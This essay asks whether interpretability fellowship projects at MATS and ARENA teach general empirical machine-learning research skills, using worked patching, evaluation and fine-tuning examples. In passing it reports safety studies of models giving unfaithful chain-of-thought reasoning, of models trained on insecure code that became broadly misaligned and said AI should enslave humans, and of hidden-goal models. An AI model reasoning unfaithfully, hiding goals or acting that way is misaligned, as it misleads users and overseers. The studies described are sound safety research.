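# Interpretability projects as general training in empirical machine learning research

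## Interpretability fellowships and the claim that their skills transfer

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. It is part of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and many newcomers to the field do their first supervised research project on it. They usually do this project in a fellowship, a funded program lasting a few months in which each newcomer works under a mentor. One defence of these projects is that they are good training, whatever their findings. On this view, someone who has spent three months running experiments on the inside of a language model has learned how to run machine learning experiments in general, and can go on to other kinds of safety work.

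### The research areas

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a given input. Together they make up the model's internals, which ordinary users never see.

Interpretability researchers study the internals of neural networks, and those who call their work "mechanistic" try to identify the steps a network carries out. In one well-known example, a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find which parts of the network detect that John's name occurs twice and which parts then promote the other name, researchers alter the activations of one part at a time and measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops.

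Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do, and people can often build them using only the model's inputs and outputs. A typical question is whether a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before its answer, reflects how it reached that answer. Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues studied this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which MATS, the largest of the fellowships discussed here, lists with its Winter 2025 cohort. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that they fitted the argument to an answer they already tended to give. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

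A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can study it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also misbehaved outside coding, giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans, although they did so inconsistently. When the researchers changed the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Researchers can also use model organisms to test detection methods, because they already know what flaw a method should find. In *Diff Mining*, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues tried their method on models deliberately trained to have biases, and it identified more than a third of those biases.

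These areas overlap, since a researcher may use interpretability to locate the flaw in a model organism. MATS groups all three with several neighbouring topics in one "Empirical" track, which it defines by the methods of training, probing, fine-tuning and measuring real models. It also calls this track the most common way into technical AI safety research. Grouping the areas for admissions makes it easy to understand why people expect practice in one to help in another, but it does not establish that it does.

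### What a trainee does week by week

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) runs in Berkeley and London and has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. The current cohort started on 28 September 2026 and lasts ten weeks, and the next starts in January 2027 and lasts twelve. Applicants first choose a track (a broad research area) and then apply to streams within it. Each stream is led by one mentor or a small team of mentors, who have their own research agenda and their own say over admissions.

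According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, in the stream run by Anthropic's researchers, mentors pitch projects at an opening session, fellows spend about a week trying some of them out, and each fellow gets a project and a primary mentor in the second week. In other streams, the mentor sets the direction. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow works 40 hours a week on the research, meets the mentor for at least an hour a week, and exchanges messages with them in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a member of MATS's staff who follows the project and helps when it stalls. Fellows have traditionally submitted a written research plan around the halfway point, and they present their results at a symposium at the end.

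Many MATS fellows continue their research through a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received. MATS (2026) estimates that extensions account for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. So when alumni credit MATS with teaching them something, they may be referring to a year or more of research.

Some interpretability fellows also go through a training phase before their fellowship. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, runs one online. In the winter of 2023–24 it lasted about five weeks. Participants spent three weeks watching Nanda do research live, reading papers together and programming in pairs, and then each pair had two weeks to do a small project. Nanda admitted 30 people and chose 10 of them for the fellowship, mainly based on their projects. In *Neel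 Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda reports having helped 8 to 10 people who missed out on the fellowship in a later cohort write papers based on their short projects.

A bootcamp is a different thing, a taught course of some weeks with exercises and a short final project. The main example is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which takes place at a shared office for AI safety organisations in London. ARENA (2026) describes the round of 25 May to 26 June 2026 as follows:

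- An optional opening week covered the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, the programming library that most researchers use to build them. Participants spent one day building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch.
- The next week was on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and on interpretability. Participants replicated key published results, among them the one about Mary and John, which researchers call indirect object identification.
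- A week on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, included the method that companies use to train language models on human ratings.
- In the evaluations week participants thought through possible threats, wrote pipelines that generate test questions, and built and tested AI agents.
- The last week went to a capstone project, alongside career talks.

On a taught day, participants attend a morning lecture and solve exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. Most of these exercises have known solutions, whereas a fellow's project has none, so the fellow must work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. ARENA also spends only one week in five on interpretability, so participants learn it alongside evaluations and reinforcement learning. People often take part in both formats, since some ARENA alumni go on to become MATS fellows (ARENA, 2025).

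### Half of a cohort

At the symposium that closed MATS's Winter 2023–24 program, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, about a fifth of the previous cohort's final projects were on mechanistic interpretability, and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

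MATS judged that interpretability had become relatively over-represented and said that it would reduce the field's share. It wanted more evaluations, scalable oversight (methods for supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check) and AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them). By a slightly different count, interpretability made up 44% of fellows' research that winter, and MATS aimed for 35% the following summer. The shift continued in Winter 2024–25, when 87 researchers offered to mentor and MATS accepted relatively few from interpretability and relatively many from evaluations, oversight and control (Filan and Kidd, *MATS Mentor Selection*).

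Whether that corrected a serious mistake depends a good deal on what the interpretability fellows had learned. If an interpretability project is good general training, much of that cohort was also preparing for work on evaluations or model organisms, and it matters less that half the talks were on one subject. If it is not, each extra interpretability place took months of a capable person's time, and of a mentor's attention, away from the topics MATS thought neglected. The same issue comes up for ARENA. Nine of its 26 participants in 2026 chose the interpretability week as their favourite and only one chose the evaluations week, yet one participant wondered whether the course should cut back on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities had shifted.

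### The claim and the evidence it needs

The defence of interpretability as general training joins three statements together:

1. Trainees become better researchers during the program.
2. A good part of what they learn is useful outside interpretability.
3. Alumni who change topic do better work on the new topic because of what they learned.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. One fellow may have arrived already able to do everything the project required. Another may have learned a lot, but mostly the quirks of TransformerLens, a software library for reading and altering a language model's activations. A third may have picked up good general habits, moved to work on evaluations, and found that colleagues there had learned the same habits in their first month.

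Evidence that trainees improve would ideally include a measure of their research ability before and after the fellowship, preferably from someone other than the trainee. It would also include a comparison group, because capable people in their twenties tend to get better at research over a year anyway.

Whether interpretability fellowships provide general training depends on transfer, which psychologists define as better performance on one kind of work because of training on another. Transfer is "near" when the two kinds of work are alike and "far" when they differ. A fellow who has built a probe (a small classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations) to detect lying, and then finds it easier to build one for flattery, shows near transfer. If the same fellow also becomes better at designing a test of whether a coding agent obeys its instructions, and at deciding how many runs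 the test needs, that is far transfer. Near and far are the ends of a scale, and people can reasonably disagree about how far evaluations such as this one are from interpretability. Direct evidence of transfer would come from giving interpretability trainees a task from another area and comparing their work with that of similar people without the training.

The last statement is the hardest to support because it is about a cause. Suppose a former interpretability fellow now builds evaluations at a government institute. Her move shows that she changed topic and that an employer wanted her, but not how good her evaluations are or, if they are good, why. Her mentor may have introduced her to the people who hired her. The available jobs may also have changed. An organisation that opens ten posts in evaluations and none in interpretability will hire former interpretability fellows whether or not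 their projects taught them anything useful.

She may also have been an unusually able researcher before she started. That would be a selection effect, a difference in outcomes caused by who was admitted rather than what they were taught. The programs are highly selective. ARENA had 571 applications in 2026 for a course that 26 people completed, and MATS took 15% of its applicants in Winter 2023–24. Some applicants in that MATS round took a general programming test, and 40% of the people admitted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. If the admitted fellows later turn out to be better programmers than the rejected applicants, part of the gap existed before the program began.

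To measure a fellowship's effect, one would need to know what the same person would have done without it, or after a project on another topic. Nobody can observe this, but programs can ask their participants. MATS asked its Winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done otherwise. Of these, 24% said independent safety research without a mentor, 21% said a job at a technology company outside the field, and 13% said safety research with a mentor. The program presumably changed less for the last group than for the others. ARENA asked participants in its five-week course how long they would have needed to learn the material unsupervised. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, though one participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all. These answers are guesses from people who had just enjoyed the program, which may have biased them.

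The two versions of the counterfactual also measure different things. Comparing a fellowship with no fellowship measures the value of a mentor, a salary and three months of full-time research. It provides little evidence about the value of interpretability as a subject, because a fellow with an equally good mentor in evaluations would have had all of those too. Defending the choice of subject requires comparing alumni of interpretability projects with alumni of other projects, and how well the interpretability group must do depends on the claim. To show only that interpretability fellows can move to other areas, it is enough that they do not fall far behind when they do. To show that a future evaluations researcher should start in interpretability, they must outperform people who spent the same months on evaluations.

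## The argument, skill by skill

Supporters of interpretability as training mostly make their case in passing. Nanda came closest to stating it outright in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. After explaining that he sometimes steers people away from interpretability, and that one of his former fellows now works on AI control, he added that someone struggling to get into any area might still benefit from learning some mechanistic interpretability. They would gain technical skills, could start without much computing power or a place on an established team, and would find better teaching materials than newer areas have.

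Two other versions of the argument appeared in the comments on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). The post argued that interpretability was unlikely to do much to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that too many junior researchers were choosing it. One commenter, who had just run a round of the ARENA bootcamp, wrote that its capstone projects existed to give people engineering skills and experience of working in a group, and that many participants picked interpretability because it suited that purpose. Another guessed that even if the field turned out to be useless in itself, it would still supply "endless puzzles" for people learning technical machine learning.

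All three claims are about getting started. Nobody in these exchanges claimed that a future evaluations researcher learns more from an interpretability project than from an evaluations project with an equally good mentor.

Critics of the field have mostly attacked its research value. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. Even if that is true, the projects could still be good training, just as a chemist can learn to run a clean experiment on a compound that never becomes a drug. Segerie's complaint about junior researchers is more relevant to training, and some of his opponents accepted it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who strongly disagreed with the post as a whole, thought, based on Segerie's figures for junior projects, that people were probably giving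 interpretability too much weight. Segerie later became more optimistic about the research itself but stood by what he had written about the community's priorities.

The most direct doubt about transfer came from Tan (2024), who had worked in mechanistic interpretability. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he explained that he cared more about a model's goals and beliefs than about its low-level mechanics. In a comment under the post, he wrote that he was not sure mechanistic interpretability had taught him much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing research code that runs efficiently at scale. It had taught him not to fool himself, to hack things together, and to quickly produce a first graph he could show people. He valued those habits but did not count them as concrete skills, and he noted that he was a sample of one.

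Nanda's list of what makes a good researcher, from the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, looks a lot like Tan's list of what he did learn. Nanda named quick and rough coding, fast iteration, deciding what to do next under uncertainty, scepticism about one's own results, and "research taste", meaning good intuitions about which problems and experiments will be fruitful. In 2023, MATS described its teaching in similarly general terms. It wanted fellows to gain breadth (knowing the literature and the available tools), depth (forming testable hypotheses and carrying out the research) and epistemology (among other things, working out which threat a project addresses). Tan and Nanda seem to agree about the habits, and the open question is how much of the work in other areas consists of using them. Following one experiment from each area helps here.

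### An activation patching experiment

Activation patching is one of the first techniques an interpretability trainee learns. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and looks at how the output changes. The numbers in this example and the next two are invented.

The clean input is the sentence about Mary and John in which John gives the drink, so the model should continue with "Mary". In the altered input Mary gives the drink, so the model should continue with "John". A language model gives every possible next word a raw score called a logit. The trainee subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" and gets 3.0 on the clean input and -1.0 on the altered one. The odds are therefore about 20 to 1 in favor of "Mary" on the clean input and nearly 3 to 1 in favor of "John" on the altered one.

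**Hypothesis.** The trainee suspects that one attention head, a unit that moves information from earlier words to later ones, provides the signal that the rest of the network uses to choose a name. If so, copying that head's activation from the clean run into the altered run should shift the model's output back towards "Mary", a prediction that could fail.

**Intervention.** The trainee copies that one activation and leaves the rest of the altered run alone. The two sentences have the same number of words, so their positions line up. Otherwise, the copied activation might carry information about sentence length as well as about names.

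**Metric.** After patching, the score is 2.2. The trainee expresses this as a share of the distance between the two original runs:

(2.2 - (-1.0)) / (3.0 - (-1.0)) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 80%

Even this mechanical-looking step required the trainee to choose what to measure. Suppose they had instead used the probability of "Mary" when the only options are the two names. That probability is 95% on the clean input, 27% on the altered one and 90% after patching, so the same patch now restores 92% of the effect. Both figures are correct; they differ because probabilities compress differences near 100%. Someone who knows this will not compare one paper's 92% with another's 80% when the papers use different measures. The percentages also need not add up to 100%. If one head passes its information to a second, patching either of them might restore 80%.

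**Control.** The trainee patches a head that should have nothing to do with names, and the score moves only from -1.0 to -0.8, which is 5% of the effect. So copying just any activation from the clean run is not enough to bring "Mary" back. This control does not rule out luck, though. GPT-2 Small, a model that many beginners use, has 144 attention heads. If the trainee patched all of them and reported the best, its score is probably a bit inflated by luck on this sentence, and the trainee should test that head again on fifty new sentences with other names. Interpretability researchers do not always run such checks, and a trainee whose mentor skips them may well learn to skip them too.

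### The same steps in an evaluation

Suppose the trainee moves to evaluations and wants to know whether an AI agent can find and fix security flaws in software. The agent solves 12 of 20 tasks with a plain prompt, and 15 with a prompt that also tells it to test its fix before finishing.

The hypothesis is that the agent can do more than it does with the plain prompt. The intervention is to add the instruction while keeping the model, tools and time limit the same. The metric is the share of tasks solved, 60% without the instruction and 75% with it. As a control, the trainee could add an equally long instruction with irrelevant advice, to test whether extra text alone changes the agent's behaviour. Someone who has done the patching experiment carefully will already know these steps.

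The statistics may be less familiar. Twenty tasks are a small sample, so the gap of 15 percentage points would vary from one batch of tasks to the next. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.146,

or about 15 points. The gap is therefore about one standard error wide, and if the two prompts were really equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large (in one direction or the other) about three times in ten. If the true rates were 60% and 75%, the trainee would need about 76 tasks per prompt for the gap to reach two standard errors. They could also get more out of the 20 they have by checking which individual tasks changed from failure to success, since both prompts faced the same tasks.

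A patching project can teach a trainee to handle random variation, but the trainee can also finish it without learning how. A language model computes the same activations every time it reads the same input, so repeating a patch gives the same result. An agent working through a security task over many steps may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The interpretability trainee meets random variation mainly across sentences and can easily generate more of them, whereas each extra security task might take someone a day to build.

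Some parts of the evaluation have no counterpart in the patching experiment. Someone has to build a sealed-off computer for the agent to work on, and then notice that the agent failed two tasks because a tool crashed. Someone also has to decide why these 20 tasks matter. If the worry is that criminals will use the agent against hospitals, tasks from student programming exercises provide little evidence about it. The meaning of the 75% score also depends on whether a professional solves every task in ten minutes or half of them in a week.

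### The same steps in a model organism

In the third example, the trainee wants a model organism that flatters its users, so they fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on 2,000 conversations in which the assistant agrees with the user's mistakes. On 200 new questions, the fine-tuned model endorses a false claim 62% of the time, compared with 10% for the original.

Fine-tuning on any set of conversations can change a model, so the flattering conversations may not account for the whole 52-point rise. To check, the trainee trains a control model on 2,000 ordinary conversations of similar length in which the assistant corrects mistakes about as often as the original model would. The control endorses false claims 14% of the time, which leaves 48 points attributable to the flattery. Betley and colleagues used the computer security class version of their training data for the same purpose.

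The control matters even more when someone uses the organism to test a detection method. If the method flags nine out of ten flattering models but also seven out of ten control models, it is mostly detecting recent fine-tuning. A trainee who has learned to patch an irrelevant head has a good chance of thinking to check this. Of the three examples, this is probably the best case for far transfer.

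The patching project does not teach the trainee how to make the organism, which includes debugging its training. In ordinary programming a mistake often produces an error message that points to the line responsible, but Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in machine learning the model just performs badly, and that learning to debug it is a skill of its own. To make the organism, the trainee also has to write the flattering conversations, decide how long to train, and train several models of each kind, because two runs on the same data can turn out differently.

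### What carries over and what is missing

The three examples suggest the following division for a typical short project, in which a newcomer studies a model that someone else has trained.

| Skill | In an interpretability project | In evaluations or model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | | |
| Stating a hypothesis that could fail | This head carries the name | This prompt brings out more ability; this data causes flattery |
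| Changing one thing | Copy one activation | Swap the prompt or the training data |
| Choosing a metric | Logits or probabilities | Tasks solved; rate of flattery |
| Running a control | Patch an unrelated head | Add irrelevant advice; train on ordinary conversations |
| Judging random variation | Repeat over many sentences | Repeat over tasks, runs and trained models |
| Writing quick experimental code | Daily | Daily |
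| **Mostly missing** | | |
| Large-scale training | The trainee downloads a finished model | Building organisms from large models |
| Reinforcement learning | Rare | Building organisms that learn a flaw through reward |
| Test infrastructure | A notebook is usually enough | Sealed-off computers, automatic grading, logs |
| Threat modelling (working out who or what could cause harm, and how) | Optional | Choosing which abilities or flaws to study |
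| Human baselines (how people do on the same task) | Rare | Judging what a score means |

The shared half includes most of what people mean by scientific thinking, but the missing half includes much of what a new colleague would have to do in the first month. Tan's complaint fits this division closely, as does Nanda's account of what AI companies want. He told 80,000 Hours that they prize the ability to work in a large codebase shared by hundreds of people, and that this is hard to learn anywhere else. Independent researchers can often get by with small, rough code in a notebook. An evaluations team at a small nonprofit might not mind if a new hire had only that experience, but a team that runs thousands of agents at once would.

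Deploying a method at a company takes further skills that a short project seldom involves. Nanda listed what his colleagues consider before they adopt a safety technique: whether it solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse at other things, how much it costs to run, and how much work it takes to fit into existing systems. He said that academic researchers often overlook the side effects. A probe that catches every harmful request is useless if it also flags a large share of ordinary ones, and papers often don't check for this. A newcomer's evaluations project can easily miss these points too.

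Interpretability projects also vary widely. Nanda described one to 80,000 Hours in which his team investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. The researchers started by reading the model's chain of thought and changing its prompt, expecting to need more elaborate tools later. They found that the model was just confused, and they stopped there. Such a project differs little from an evaluation, and a trainee who worked on it would have needed little adjustment to move to evaluations. Nanda also described a project in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Only some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler pieces that people can often recognise as concepts. That study needed a model organism and a comparison between groups of people, but it also needed far more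 staff than a fellowship project has.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved further in this direction. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to whatever helps most with making advanced AI go well, including much work that is not mechanistic interpretability. Training in that style should transfer better to evaluations than a project on how a small network adds numbers, because it includes more of the work that evaluations involve. This helps interpretability fellows, but it is odd support for the training argument, because it suggests that interpretability best prepares people for other areas when it resembles work in those areas.

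Some fellows also arrive with the shared skills. The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey looks for scientific thinking, relevant mathematics, programming experience and conscientiousness when selecting fellows for his MATS stream, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page.

### Practising the target work directly

The obvious way to train people to build evaluations is to have them build evaluations. In his post, Segerie complained that people defended interpretability research with a long list of possible benefits, and he argued that it would be better to pursue each benefit directly. That principle applies at least as well to teaching. An evaluations project involves everything in the shared half of the table and much of the missing half.

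The usual reply is that interpretability allows more practice. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a beginner needs only a free online notebook, and that experiments give fast feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that in ten weeks a trainee can complete 60 cycles of guess, experiment and result in interpretability, but only 20 in some other area because each experiment there takes days. The interpretability trainee then learns more about the other area if each of their cycles teaches more than a third as much about it as a cycle in that area would. A third seems quite achievable for the skills the two areas share, but an interpretability cycle teaches almost nothing about the skills that interpretability doesn't exercise, and more repetitions don't make up for that.

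This reply is strong when the comparison is with reinforcement learning on large models, where a single run can take days and cost more than a newcomer can pay. It is much weaker when the comparison is with evaluations. Arcuschin and colleagues needed only inputs and outputs for their "Is X bigger than Y?" study, and a beginner can run a small version of it in an afternoon for very little money. Where the two areas allow the same number of cycles, an interpretability cycle would have to be as useful as a direct one, and it is hard to see why it would be. Small model organisms fall in between, since fine-tuning a modest model takes hours rather than minutes.

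Feedback is also slower for some skills than others. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, and within days or weeks whether they designed a good experiment, but may need months to find out whether the whole project was a good idea. In ten weeks, a fellow could therefore get feedback on their code several hundred times, on their experiments perhaps ten times, and on their choice of project once at most. Interpretability speeds up feedback on code but does little for feedback on project choice, which takes months in any subject. This is why Nanda advises newcomers to rely on a mentor's research taste at first and not worry much about their own.

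Fast experiments can also become a way to avoid thinking. A commenter who agreed with Segerie had met clever people stuck in aimless exploration, collecting activations without knowing how to interpret them. Nanda defends exploration as a stage that often takes up more than half of an interpretability project, but he wants trainees to ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and to change tools if they haven't. So the quality of the practice depends on someone, usually the mentor, making sure they ask.

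A particular person may also have good practical reasons to choose an interpretability project, though these don't make the subject itself better training. They may find a good interpretability mentor and no evaluations mentor, or they may enjoy interpretability more and work harder at it. Nanda did three internships in AI safety without much enjoying any of them before he found a field that suited him.

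Nanda does not take the argument much further than this. He thinks people in AI safety overestimate how easily researchers can switch between areas. He told 80,000 Hours that someone driven and flexible could probably succeed in most areas. Someone whose strength is careful empirical science would also do well in AI control, he said, but that strength would help them less in much of ordinary machine learning. He added that he had no randomised trial to support these claims. He also thinks a person with no strong preference should probably choose an area that attracts fewer people than interpretability.

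### When agents write the code

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs from instructions in ordinary language. They challenge the training argument because the first kind of programming they took over, writing small experimental programs, is also the skill that interpretability's short feedback loops train fastest. In a 2025 interview published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda already recommended agents for code that nobody would build on later. He expected harder engineering skills, such as finding one's way around a huge codebase, to stay valuable for longer, but short interpretability projects don't teach those skills. Agents have become much more capable since that interview.

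In the patching example, an agent can write the code, patch all 144 heads and draw the graph within minutes. The trainee still has to judge whether 80% means anything, whether the answer depends on using logits, and whether the best of 144 heads was just lucky. Agents make it easier to mistake luck for a real effect, because they can try everything with almost no effort. The same goes for an evaluation in which an agent tries thirty prompts and reports the one with the highest score. If these judgements are most of what remains, the trainee spends more of each project on the shared half of the table and less on the quirks of a particular software library, which ought to help transfer.

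Delegating code to an agent also puts the trainee in a position like their supervisor's. Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, often does not read their code, and hopes it is not full of bugs. He can do that because he has years of experience recognizing suspicious results. A newcomer who delegates the code in the first week has no such experience. In 2025, Nanda advised people learning to program to write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor, and he gave the ARENA exercises as an example. He thought that refusing to use these tools was a mistake when the aim was to get a result rather than to learn.

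A fellowship project has both aims, so mentors have to choose. One sensible arrangement is for fellows to write their first few patching experiments by hand, including the control, and then let an agent run the later ones while they check its work. A mentor could test whether this was enough by planting an error in the code, such as a patch that copies the activation at the wrong word, and seeing whether the fellow notices the odd numbers. To test whether the skill transfers, the mentor could plant a similar error in an evaluation, such as a grader that counts crashed runs as failures.

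Building a sealed-off computer with automatic grading for an evaluations project used to take a newcomer weeks, which was a fair reason to choose an interpretability project that needed only a notebook and a small model. If a coding agent can build most of it in a day, a trainee in evaluations can run a first experiment nearly as soon as one in interpretability, and also practises threat modelling and human baselines. So although coding agents may make interpretability projects more general as training, they may also remove much of the reason to prefer them to the alternatives.

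## How well interpretability research tests its own hypotheses

The patching project resembled an evaluation or a model organism mainly in that it gave practice at testing a guess. A trainee gets that practice only if the experiment can show that the guess is wrong. If a method gives encouraging results whether or not an explanation is right, a fellow who uses it for ten weeks mostly practises producing explanations that look good. Since 2023, several groups of researchers, some of them MATS fellows, have checked popular interpretability methods for this problem and found it fairly often.

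### A patch that works for the wrong reason

The activation patching in the Mary and John example replaced the whole activation of one attention head. One can treat an activation's numbers as coordinates in space, and many researchers think a model represents a concept as a direction in that space. They therefore patch only along that direction. To find it, they often run an optimiser that searches for a patch with the desired effect on the model's answer.

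*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this search can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has only two coordinates. The first is 4 on the clean input and -4 on the altered one, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is 0 on both inputs, although raising it would make the model answer "Mary". Patching either coordinate alone does nothing, because the first has no effect and the second has the same value in both runs.

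Now the trainee patches along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule is to measure how far each activation extends along v and add the difference to the altered run:

patched = altered + (clean · v - altered · v) v = (-4, 0) + (8/√2) v = (-4, 0) + (4, 4) = (0, 4)

The second coordinate is now 4, a value it doesn't take on either input, and the model answers "Mary". The patch has used a difference that affects nothing to activate a pathway that is normally inactive, but a trainee who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores the name along the diagonal.

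Makelov and colleagues found this happening in a real language model on the Mary and John task. The optimiser found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier researchers had concluded that this layer contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in experiments on factual recall, where it may explain why people can edit a fact by changing weights that don't appear to store it. They also argued that most layers of this type will contain such a direction if they sit between two parts that pass information to each other. They thought it unlikely that so many layers really represent the name in two places whose effects cancel out, which is another possible explanation.

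Patching along a direction can also work properly. On the same task, the researchers found another direction that did carry the position of the names, and they confirmed its role with experiments that measured more than the model's final answer. Trainees need the habit of coming up with a rival explanation and running an experiment that distinguishes it from the original. In the toy example, that means patching each coordinate on its own and becoming suspicious if patching both works but patching either one alone doesn't.

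### High scores from random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to one concept the model uses, such as legal terminology.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise the following quantity, where x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version and the z's are the weights in the sum:

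‖x - x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + ...)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many latents at once, with λ setting the balance. The formula doesn't refer to concepts, so researchers have to check separately whether the latents correspond to any. Usually, a language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active, and the latent gets a high interpretability score if the predictions are good.

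Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared automated interpretability scores for trained and random networks. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random numbers in place of the trained weights. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and random versions and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. To confirm that the method could produce low scores, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

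The likely reason is that text has a lot of structure before any network processes it. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a latent for it. In one untrained model, Heap and colleagues found latents for "papers" and "trainers", which are easy to describe and therefore score well. In the later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of words, and some of those latents also had good descriptions. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues argued that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they did not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

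A fellow who reports a high score for a trained model therefore also needs to report a random baseline, the score for an untrained model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had already found that some popular methods for showing which pixels an image model relied on gave similar results for untrained models. In 2023, Anthropic researchers compared autoencoders on trained and random language models and found clearly different scores, but those models had a single layer, so the comparison needed repeating when people moved on to larger models.

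Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first trained four popular autoencoder designs on artificial data, so that they would know the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200, and some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

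They then moved to two real language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. In one version of the autoencoder, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point throughout training. Its latents had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training. This is less damning than it looks, because a direction that meets the constraint can still have a component of 0.6 pointing somewhere new (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance accounted for fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and scores on a test of editing facts (making the model place Paris in Japan while leaving its language as French) fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

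On one test, however, even completely random directions did as well as the normal ones. The researchers picked the single latent that best identified a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and measured how accurately it did so. Both the normal and the random version scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. This is the same problem as choosing the best of 144 attention heads, but on a larger scale. Each Gemma autoencoder had 73,728 latents, and some of them will match almost any concept by luck.

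### Simple competing methods

A sparse autoencoder can beat a random baseline and still be no more useful than a much simpler method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in a MATS project, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes on an autoencoder's latents for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They compared these probes with five standard methods, such as logistic regression, applied directly to the model's activations. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

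With this many methods and settings, the highest score on any task will be partly luck, so the researchers chose the best method on one set of examples and measured its performance on a separate test set. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than with the standard methods alone. They had expected autoencoders to help when data was scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, but they found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

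One episode from the project would make a good exercise for trainees. At first, autoencoder probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the researchers let the autoencoder probes use every word of a text instead of only the last one, the figure rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. It fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could use the whole text too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from the extra words.

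The held-out test also has to differ enough from the training data. One latent scored 0.99 at identifying English texts that contained the phrase "living room", on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score dropped to 0.64. A trainee who had tested it only on more English sentences would have thought they had found the concept of a living room, rather than something closer to the English phrase.

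At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested on different kinds of requests from those in the training examples. Simple probes on the raw activations did better than autoencoders, so the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

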